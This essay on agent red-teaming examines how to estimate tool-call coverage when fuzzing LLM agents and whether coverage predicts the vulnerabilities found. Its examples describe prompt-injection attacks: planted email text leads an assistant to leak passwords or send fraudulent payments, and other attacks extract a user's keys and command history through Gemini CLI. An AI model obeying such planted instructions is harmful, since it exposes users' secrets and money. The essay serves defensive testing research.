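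Suppose a tester makes 100 runs of the office assistant and observes 40 distinct sequences, of which 24 occur once and 6 occur twice. The tester wants to know how likely the next run is to show a new sequence, which is the discovery probability. One way to estimate it is to set aside one of the 100 runs at random and ask whether its sequence occurs in any of the other 99. If not, that run would have been a discovery had it come last. This is true of exactly 24 runs, so the estimate is 24/100, or 0.24. In general, if f1 is the number of sequences seen once in n runs,

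```
discovery probability ≈ f1 / n
```

This is the Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War.

Estimating the number of unseen sequences also requires f2, the number of sequences seen exactly twice. Suppose there are M rare sequences, and each occurs λ times on average in a campaign of this length. If any one of them is unlikely in a single run, the expected numbers that occur zero, one and two times are approximately

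```
unseen = M × e^(−λ)
f1     = M × λ × e^(−λ)
f2     = M × (λ²/2) × e^(−λ)
```

Neither M nor λ is known, but both disappear if the tester squares f1 and divides by twice f2:

```
f1² / (2 × f2) = M × e^(−λ) = unseen
estimated total = sequences seen + f1² / (2 × f2)
```

This formula is called Chao1. In the example, 24² / 12 gives 48 unseen sequences, for a total of 88. Böhme also multiplies the unseen count by (n − 1)/n, which reduces it here to 47.5. The derivation assumes all rare sequences are equally likely. If some are much rarer than others, the formula tends to underestimate the total, so statisticians treat Chao1 as a lower bound.

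*AgentAssay* calculates path coverage by dividing the number of distinct paths seen by the total that Chao1 estimates. For the office assistant's tool sequences, this gives 40/88, or 45%.

Coverage is much higher when sequences are weighted by how often they occur. The discovery probability is 24%, so the next run has a 76% chance of repeating a known sequence. The sequences seen in testing therefore account for 76% of the assistant's runs, although they are only about 45% of the different sequences. The 48 unseen sequences share the remaining 24%, an average of about 0.5% each. The tester would need about 600 runs to have a 95% chance of observing one particular sequence that rare.

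Estimates from 100 runs are also imprecise. A standard approximate formula gives a 95% interval of about 56 to 181 for the total number of sequences, so coverage could be between 22% and 71%. *AgentAssay* reports no path coverage scores from its own experiments, so it is unclear how wide these intervals are in practice.

The estimates can still help a tester decide whether to continue. Under a related formula in Böhme's paper, another 100 runs should reveal about 19 new sequences and bring coverage to 67%. Reaching 90% would take roughly 340 more runs, but ecologists usually advise against predicting beyond twice the original sample size, so that figure is much less reliable.

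### A percentage that can fall after a discovery

Path coverage responds oddly to new evidence, because a single run can change both the number of sequences seen and the estimated total. The table starts from the office assistant's 100 runs and shows two possible results of the next run. It then shows two other campaigns of 100 runs in which sequences hardly ever repeat:

| Campaign | Seen | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimated total | Coverage |
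|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original 100 runs | 40 | 24 | 6 | 88 | 45% |
| Run 101 shows a new sequence | 41 | 25 | 6 | 93 | 44% |
| Run 101 repeats a sequence seen once | 40 | 23 | 7 | 78 | 51% |
| 100 runs, of which only two match | 99 | 98 | 1 | 4,901 | 2% |
| 100 runs, all different | 100 | 100 | 0 | 5,050 | 2% |

A new sequence lowers the score by about one and a half points, while a repeat raises it by six. *AgentAssay* acknowledges that path coverage can fall temporarily and shows that the effect fades as the number of observed paths grows. Still, a fuzzer should guide its search by novelty alone and calculate the percentage only for the tester, because choosing inputs by the percentage would reward prompts that lead to familiar behaviour.

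The last two rows show what happens when nearly every sequence is unique, as is likely with coding agents that take 50 or more steps. *AgentAssay*'s formula divides by the number of sequences seen twice, so it is undefined when there are none. A variant in Böhme's paper instead estimates the number of unseen sequences as f1 × (f1 − 1)/2. This gives a total of 5,050 for 100 different sequences and 20,100 for 200. These totals depend only on the number of runs, so they show nothing about the agent except that its true total is large.

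If an agent can always make one more search, the number of possible sequences is unlimited, so the percentage covered is meaningless. Good-Turing still works in this case. If all 100 runs differ, it gives a discovery probability of 100%, correctly indicating that the next run will almost certainly be new.

Testers can get more useful estimates by counting transitions, which recur much more often. One run contains several transitions, so f1 is now the number of transitions that appeared in exactly one run, and f1/n estimates the expected number of new transitions in the next run. If three of the office assistant's transitions appeared in only one of 100 runs, the next run should add 0.03 new transitions on average. The total number of distinct transitions also can't exceed 25.

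### When the fuzzer changes what it samples

These formulas all assume that each behaviour's probability stays constant throughout the campaign. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, explains that the statistics can handle random variation between runs if the runs are independent and these probabilities don't change.

A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption by design, because mutating a promising input makes related behaviour more likely. For example, the first 90 runs of a campaign might leave six sequences that have occurred only once. The fuzzer then finds a productive seed, and five of the next ten runs each produce one new sequence. If all 11 sequences have still occurred only once, the Good-Turing estimate of the discovery probability is 11%, although the current rate is closer to 50%. A tester who stopped at that point would miss the most productive part of the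 campaign.

Böhme calls this adaptive bias, and his own example shows it. AFL fuzzed an image library for a week. After ten minutes, it had covered 70.5% of the program's statements, and the formula predicted that coverage would reach 71.7% after fifteen minutes. It actually reached 83.3%, and Böhme attributes the jump to AFL's adaptive sampling.

Estimates of the number of paths through the same library were first too high and then too low. The Chao1 estimate was about 6,370 after 12 hours of fuzzing and about 5,200 after 24 hours, which suggested that AFL had found 97.9% of all paths by then. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimate was 5,408.

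Böhme expects adaptive bias to shrink during a campaign, because discoveries become rarer and the fuzzer's sampling changes less. In his tests of AFL on six programs, with ten campaigns of 100 hours each, the estimates became more accurate as AFL generated more inputs. Agent testers can rely on this improvement less, because an agent fuzzer with 100 runs may stop while its sampling is still changing quickly. AFL generated 63.6 million inputs in the first 12 hours on the image library.

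In 2018, Böhme proposed two ways to correct the bias. One is to adapt a method from ecology, where researchers also search more intensively around a find and then weight their results to compensate. The other is to compare predictions with results during the campaign. After 50 runs, for example, a tester could predict how many new sequences the next 50 will produce, then check. If the prediction is far too low, the tester should not rely on the next one.

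Another remedy is to keep the estimate separate from the search. The tester writes a fixed collection of prompts, draws from it at random for some of the runs, and calculates f1 and f2 from those runs alone. The fuzzer uses the remaining runs. The estimate then satisfies the assumption of constant probabilities, but it describes the fixed collection of prompts instead of those the fuzzer evolves. The random draws also use up part of a small budget of runs.

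### When an attacker samples differently

Böhme also uses the discovery probability as an upper bound on the chance that the next run fails, when no run has failed so far. He counts a failing run as a different species from a harmless run with the same sequence. The first failure would therefore be a new species, so the next run can't be more likely to fail than to show something new. For the office assistant, this bound is 24%. Agent testers can get a tighter bound by counting failures directly. If the 100 runs are independent and none fails, the failure rate is below about 3%, at 95% confidence.

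Both limits apply only to inputs that the same fuzzer would generate. If the fuzzer plants text in emails but never in calendar invitations, any sequence that requires a hostile invitation has zero probability in the campaign, and Chao1 does not include it among the 48 unseen sequences. The assistant could therefore have a serious weakness in how it handles invitations even with estimated coverage of 98%. The limits also depend on the oracle, because a run with a leak that the tester's checks can't detect is recorded as harmless.

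Attackers do not draw their prompts at random from the tester's collection. A prompt that the fuzzer would write once in 10,000 attempts may be the first one an experienced attacker tries, and once it works, the attacker can use it repeatedly. According to Böhme, the estimate covers an attacker whose fuzzer is no more efficient than the tester's and whose resources are no greater. That condition is hard to accept for agents, because a stronger language model may write much better attacks than the one the tester used.

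Testers can partly check whether a discovery probability reflects the agent or just the fuzzer by running a second fuzzer that uses a different mutator and plants text in different places. If the first campaign gave a discovery probability of 5% but 30% of the second fuzzer's runs show sequences the first never found, the 5% reflects the limits of the first fuzzer more than the limits of the agent's behaviour. Böhme considers it an open problem to combine estimates from several fuzzers into one that holds for all of them.

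## Whether higher coverage finds more vulnerabilities

Whether coverage is worth pursuing depends on two claims. The first is that choosing inputs by coverage helps a fuzzer find more vulnerabilities. The second is that a campaign with a higher coverage score has probably found more of them. Most of the evidence concerns the second claim and comes from ordinary software.

### How many bugs a fuzzer has found

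Comparing coverage with bugs requires counting the bugs, which is hard. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) ran AFL and a variant, AFLFast, on cxxfilt, a small tool that makes compiler-generated names readable. The fuzzers saved 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL counted as unique. AFL treats a crash as unique if it covers an edge that no earlier crash covered, or misses an edge that every earlier crash covered.

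To find out how many bugs these inputs represented, Klees and colleagues ran each input on 812 versions of the program and noted which code change stopped the crash. Nine fixes stopped the crashes for all but about 100 of the inputs, and one of the nine bugs caused 31,103 of the crashes.

The overcount also distorted the comparison between fuzzers. AFLFast found far more "unique" crashes than AFL, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But it found only slightly more bugs per run, and that difference was not statistically significant.

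Stack hashes, which group crashes by the last few function calls before the failure, did better but still gave 595 groups for the nine bugs. They also hid bugs, because about 16% of the hashes matched crashes from more than one bug. One bug had only two crashing inputs, and both shared their hashes with other bugs, so this method would have discarded it.

These results show that differences in coverage are a poor way to count bugs, but not whether fuzzers that cover more code find more bugs. Klees and colleagues recommend coverage only as a secondary measure.

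### Whether coverage and bugs rank fuzzers alike

Li, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *UNIFUZZ*, ran eight fuzzers on 20 real programs, 30 times each. Most rank correlations between lines covered and bugs found were below 0.60, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. On the network tool tcpdump, the fuzzer MOPT covered the most code, but QSYM found 204 bugs that no other fuzzer found, compared with four for MOPT.

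In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, with 20 campaigns of 23 hours for each fuzzer-program pair. They reduced 341,595 bug reports to 409 groups automatically and then to 235 bugs by hand. Within campaigns, the average correlation between branches covered and bugs found was 0.91. But the rankings of the fuzzers by final coverage and by final number of bugs found correlated at only 0.50.

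The first figure is high partly because it tracks both counts over time. Neither count can fall, so they would rise together even if covering new code did nothing to expose bugs. The same would be true of running totals of an agent's transitions and successful attacks over 100 runs. Comparing fuzzers after they have run for the same amount of time avoids this problem.

The type of coverage also matters. Böhme and colleagues looked at pairs of fuzzers that differed in both coverage and bug finding at their strictest level of statistical significance. The fuzzer that covered more branches was worse at finding bugs on 4% of programs, while the fuzzer with more distinct paths, as counted by AFL, was worse on 26%. The researchers suggest no longer using path counts to measure performance. For agents, the nearest equivalent to a path count is a count of whole tool sequences.

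Liu, Metzman and colleagues (2023) report in *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* that AFL found more bugs than AFL++ in a later competition, despite covering less code. This is only weak evidence that higher coverage doesn't always lead to more bugs found, because they measured coverage on 38 programs and bug-finding on 15 others. Each of those 15 had a single known bug, so a difference of one or two bugs could easily be chance.

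### Bug counts are noisy too

In 2026, Madadi, Lee and colleagues, in *In Bugs We Trust?*, examined whether the moderate agreement reflects a weakness of coverage or noise in the bug counts. They repeatedly split a set of test programs into two random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half and calculated how well the rankings agreed. They did this for FuzzBench, using the data from Böhme and colleagues, and for Magma:

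| Measure on one half | Measure on the other half | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs | Bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage | Bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, coverage on one half of the benchmark predicted the ranking of fuzzers by bugs found on the other half much better than bugs found on the first half did. On Magma, coverage and bugs found predicted that ranking about equally well.

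A standard correction estimates how closely two rankings would agree without noise. It divides the agreement between the measures by the square root of the product of each measure's agreement with itself:

```
corrected agreement = 0.61 / √(0.78 × 0.60) ≈ 0.89   (Magma)
```

For FuzzBench, the same formula gives 1.13, an impossible value that suggests noise could account for all of the disagreement. Coverage therefore looks like a better score than it did in the 2022 results.

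Most of the fuzzers are descendants of AFL that use coverage to guide their search, so this evidence does not show how well coverage would rank fuzzers that work differently. The bugs are also mostly memory errors in C and C++ programs, which are a different kind of failure from an agent making a harmful choice among tools that work correctly.

The results also suggest that fuzzers should be tested on more than one program. When Madadi and colleagues ranked fuzzers by the bugs they found in one program and then in another, the average agreement between the rankings was only 0.07 on FuzzBench and 0.18 on Magma. A fuzzer's rank on one agent may therefore not predict its rank on another.

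### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) adapted code coverage to neural networks by introducing neuron coverage. A neuron is a basic unit of the network that outputs a number, and it counts as covered if that number exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The reason for the new measure was similar to the case for tool-call coverage. A handful of inputs ran all of a network's code, so code coverage couldn't distinguish good test sets from bad ones.

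DeepXplore altered inputs both to activate new neurons and to make several networks built for the same task disagree. It found thousands of errors, including wrong steering decisions by networks for self-driving cars. Because it also searched directly for disagreement, these results do not establish that neuron coverage is a good sign of faults.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested that assumption in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They added a reward for neuron coverage to existing attack algorithms. Higher coverage led to test sets that found fewer defects, contained less natural-looking inputs and pushed the network towards a few of its possible answers.

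Researchers have since proposed finer measures based on patterns of activity across a layer of neurons. But in a 2022 replication with thousands of trained networks, Weiss and Tonella found that simple measures of a network's uncertainty were better than neuron coverage at identifying inputs it would get wrong. Neuron coverage alone is therefore weak evidence that a network has been well tested.

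Tool-call coverage has an advantage over neuron coverage because a tool call can directly cause harm, while an active neuron has no outside effect of its own. But testers can also raise tool-call coverage in ways irrelevant to vulnerabilities, such as by triggering extra searches.

### What the agent studies establish

No published study appears to have compared tool-call coverage with the number of distinct vulnerabilities found on an equal budget, though existing experiments address parts of the question.

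In the ablation by Zhang and colleagues, removing tool-call feedback cut the success rate by 11.1 points, which indicates that this feedback can help a search. They report how many attacker goals each version achieved, but not how many tools, transitions or sequences it reached, so it is unknown whether the more successful version had higher coverage.

*T-MAP* comes closer because it reports both attacks and tool sequences for five methods, averaged over five environments:

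| Method | Cells with a fully realised attack | Distinct successful sequences |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt per cell | 1.9% | 1.2 |
| Repeated fresh prompts | 10.0% | 6.0 |
| Refining a prompt from its own trace | 15.6% | 9.2 |
| Evolution without trace analysis | 32.5% | 12.8 |
| T-MAP | 57.8% | 21.8 |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns, but the last column counts only sequences from successful attacks. A method with few successes therefore cannot score highly in it, however widely it explores. A fair test would also count sequences from failed runs.

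Other results show that coverage does not always predict success. In Jung and colleagues' simulation, agents used fewer of the available tools under STAC than under TRACE, yet STAC's scenarios caused harm about four times as often. The tools compared with FLARE nearly matched its coverage of agent behaviours but, without a suitable oracle, found only crashes.

*Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) measures how much existing safety benchmarks miss by deriving safety rules from a benchmark and checking how often newly generated test cases fall outside them. In an email environment with GPT-4o-mini, 56.4% of cases from the paper's own generator fell outside the rules, compared with 40.0% from SIRAJ and 31.8% from a model that wrote cases directly. The paper also tracks this rate as the number of cases rises from 10 to 100. These results are evidence that benchmarks leave out many unsafe patterns of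 tool use, but they do not show how many separate flaws those patterns reveal.

### Deciding whether a run did harm

Agent testers can't rely on crashes as an automatic oracle, so they have to write a check for each kind of harm or use a model as the judge. Either choice can distort the apparent link between coverage and vulnerabilities.

Hand-written checks are precise but limit which harms a study can include. For their OpenClaw test, Zhang and colleagues started with 74 skills that security scanners had flagged. They chose ten whose malicious behaviour would be observable in the agent's trace and wrote a check for each. This selection is sensible, but it favours harms that show up in tool calls. A study that selected its flaws this way could make tool-call coverage look more useful than it is.

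A model judge can assess many more kinds of harm. *T-MAP* validated its judge by having human annotators rate 96 runs on the judge's four-level scale, from refused to fully realised. The rank correlation between the judge and the humans was 0.831. Three other models agreed with the judge more closely, at 0.89 to 0.97, so the models may share errors that people would catch.

A correlation of 0.831 is good for ranking runs, but it doesn't measure how often the judge raises false alarms. The 96 runs were spread evenly across the four levels, whereas real successes may be rare. Suppose two of 100 runs succeed and the judge wrongly counts 5% of the others as successes. It then reports about seven successes, five of them false.

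If the judge raises more false alarms on unusual traces, it would inflate the flaw count for coverage-guided search, because searching for novelty produces more of these traces. In T-MAP, the judge's verdicts also determine which prompts are kept, so the search can accumulate prompts that were rated too highly. An experiment should therefore count flaws with a separate check that does not guide the search.

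### Deciding whether two attacks reveal the same flaw

Even a perfect oracle only identifies harmful runs, and many of those may share a cause. For example, only VeriGrey achieved three of the ten attacker goals on Gemini CLI: sending out the user's command history, extracting private keys and changing the shell's settings. According to Zhang and colleagues, all three exploit the shell's access to files outside the project. Confining the shell to the project would probably stop all three, so a developer might count them as one flaw.

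Tool sequences don't solve this problem. If planted text gets the office assistant to leak a file after one search in one run and after two in another, one flaw has produced two sequences. Two flaws can also produce the same sequence. The assistant might search the mailbox and then email a password it found there, or search the mailbox and then send a fraudulent payment request, following instructions in an incoming message. A filter for secrets would stop the first email but not the second.

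Klees and colleagues offer a better definition, under which two inputs reveal the same bug if one minimal fix stops both. For agents, it is important that the fix be minimal. The tool filter reduced VeriGrey's success rate on AgentDojo by three-quarters, but treating everything it stopped as one flaw would merge unrelated problems. It is also harder to tell whether a fix has worked on an agent, because an attack that works in 10% of runs has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row with no fix.

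Some flaws can't be fixed with a small change. If the model itself tends to obey instructions in tool outputs, developers may have to retrain it, which also changes much of its other behavior.

Automatic grouping could help when a study produces thousands of successful runs. *ProbeLLM* (2026) groups language models' wrong answers into clusters, and models with higher error rates had more clusters, with a correlation of 0.864. A method that merely split more errors into more groups would produce the same correlation, so it is weak evidence for the paper's claim that the clusters capture real variety. For agents, clusters are better suited to sorting runs for human review than to counting flaws.

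### What scarce runs change

Each of Zhang and colleagues' campaigns on AgentDojo had 100 executions, while AFL++'s sample screen shows 27.4 million. For Gemini CLI, they allowed only 50 runs for each set of five goals because of the cost, and for OpenClaw they allowed 20 per skill.

Results from such short campaigns may not hold for longer ones. In one of the tests by Klees and colleagues, AFL was significantly ahead of AFLFast after six hours but behind after 24. Madadi and colleagues measured how long fuzzer rankings on FuzzBench took to reach an agreement of at least 0.9 with the final ranking. The coverage ranking took one hour to reach that level, while the bug ranking took 21 of the 23 hours. A study that compares agent fuzzers after 100 runs should therefore also report how the gap between them changed during the campaign.

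Slow agent runs also weaken one of the main arguments for coverage, which is that it takes almost no time to compute. AFL needs a signal that fast because a slower one would greatly reduce the number of runs. An agent run already involves many requests to a model, so one more request to analyse the trace adds relatively little time. Tool-call coverage should therefore be compared with richer signals that would be too slow for ordinary fuzzers.

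### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would change only the rule for keeping failed prompts. Every version of the fuzzer would use the same starting prompts, mutator, information for the mutator, number of runs and oracle, and would give every seed the same energy. One rule would keep a prompt if its run shows a new tool, another if it shows a new transition, and a third if it shows a new sequence. A fourth, abstracted state, would keep a prompt if its run shows a new transition between classes of calls, with calls classed by their arguments and by whether the agent has read untrusted text.

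The four rules would keep very different numbers of prompts, so each needs its own control, which keeps prompts at random but at the same rate as the rule at each stage of the campaign. This makes eight versions. Comparing each rule with its control separates the benefit of recognising new behaviour from the benefit of discarding prompts.

Testers should choose the starting prompts as carefully as the rules. On one program, Klees and colleagues found that AFLFast produced more than 1,000 crashes when it started from an empty file, but only 24 when it started from a small valid file, where AFL produced 23. Testers should repeat the comparison with both simple and strong attack templates, because feedback may add little when the templates are already strong.

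#### Agents with known flaws

The test agents should contain flaws that the researchers can switch off one at a time. Some could be real flaws from earlier versions of an agent, paired with the developers' fixes, and others could be planted in the scaffold or the tools, such as a missing check on an email's recipient. The flaws should require different numbers of tool calls, and some should differ from normal behaviour only in the tool-call arguments. Otherwise the choice of flaws could favour one coverage rule over another.

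Planted flaws can give misleading results because they are often shallow and easy for fuzzers to find, as Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) note in *SoK*. In tests by Li and colleagues, the fuzzer VUzzer64 found significantly more flaws than AFL on all four programs with planted flaws. On the 20 real programs, it found significantly more than AFL on at most one and significantly fewer on ten. Evaluations should therefore keep the results for real and planted flaws separate, and people who did not design the fuzzers should plant the flaws.

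To find what caused a successful attack, researchers would rerun it with each flaw switched off in turn. If the attack works in eight of ten runs with all flaws present and in none of ten with the recipient check flaw switched off, that flaw is almost certainly necessary. Less reliable attacks need more reruns. These reruns should not count against the search budget, because versions that find more attacks would then have fewer runs left for searching. Attacks that still work with every known flaw switched off need human review.

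#### How many agents and campaigns

Schloegel and colleagues reviewed 150 fuzzing papers and found that researchers interpreted "a sufficient number of trials" as anything from three to 20. They tried to reproduce the results of eight papers and could not fully support the claims. They summarize earlier guidelines as recommending at least ten programs with ten campaigns each, and preferably 20 of both.

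Ten agents with 20 campaigns per version would be a reasonable start. On a single agent, 20 campaigns give a 90% chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation in the number of flaws found. Pooling the results from all ten agents could detect a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The agents should vary in their number of tools, because *Fuzzing* (2022) found that program size and the starting inputs affect how fuzzers rank. Keeping some agents hidden until the final test, as Liu and colleagues did with 24 of their 53 test programs, would stop designers from tuning their rules to the test set.

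With 300 runs per campaign, the eight versions would need 480,000 agent runs. T-MAP's prices for a small model are about $4 to $14 for 364 runs, so this would cost roughly $5,000 to $18,000, plus the cost of the reruns. Larger models would cost much more, but a research group could afford the experiment.

#### Testing coverage as a score

The same data could show whether coverage is a useful score. Researchers could measure coverage halfway through each campaign and check whether it predicts how many new flaws the second half finds. Comparing total coverage with total flaws would not be enough, because a successful attack often raises coverage itself by adding new transitions. They should compare only campaigns that use the same version on the same agent, and account for how many flaws each had found by the halfway point.

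The two tests could have different results. If transition novelty beats its random partner but halfway coverage does not predict later discoveries, testers should use transitions to guide the search and leave the coverage percentage out of their safety reports. If halfway coverage predicts later discoveries but transition novelty does not beat its random partner, coverage could help testers decide which campaigns to continue. If the abstracted state is the only signal that beats its partner, the benefit depends on how testers classify calls, and they should report those classes with every result.
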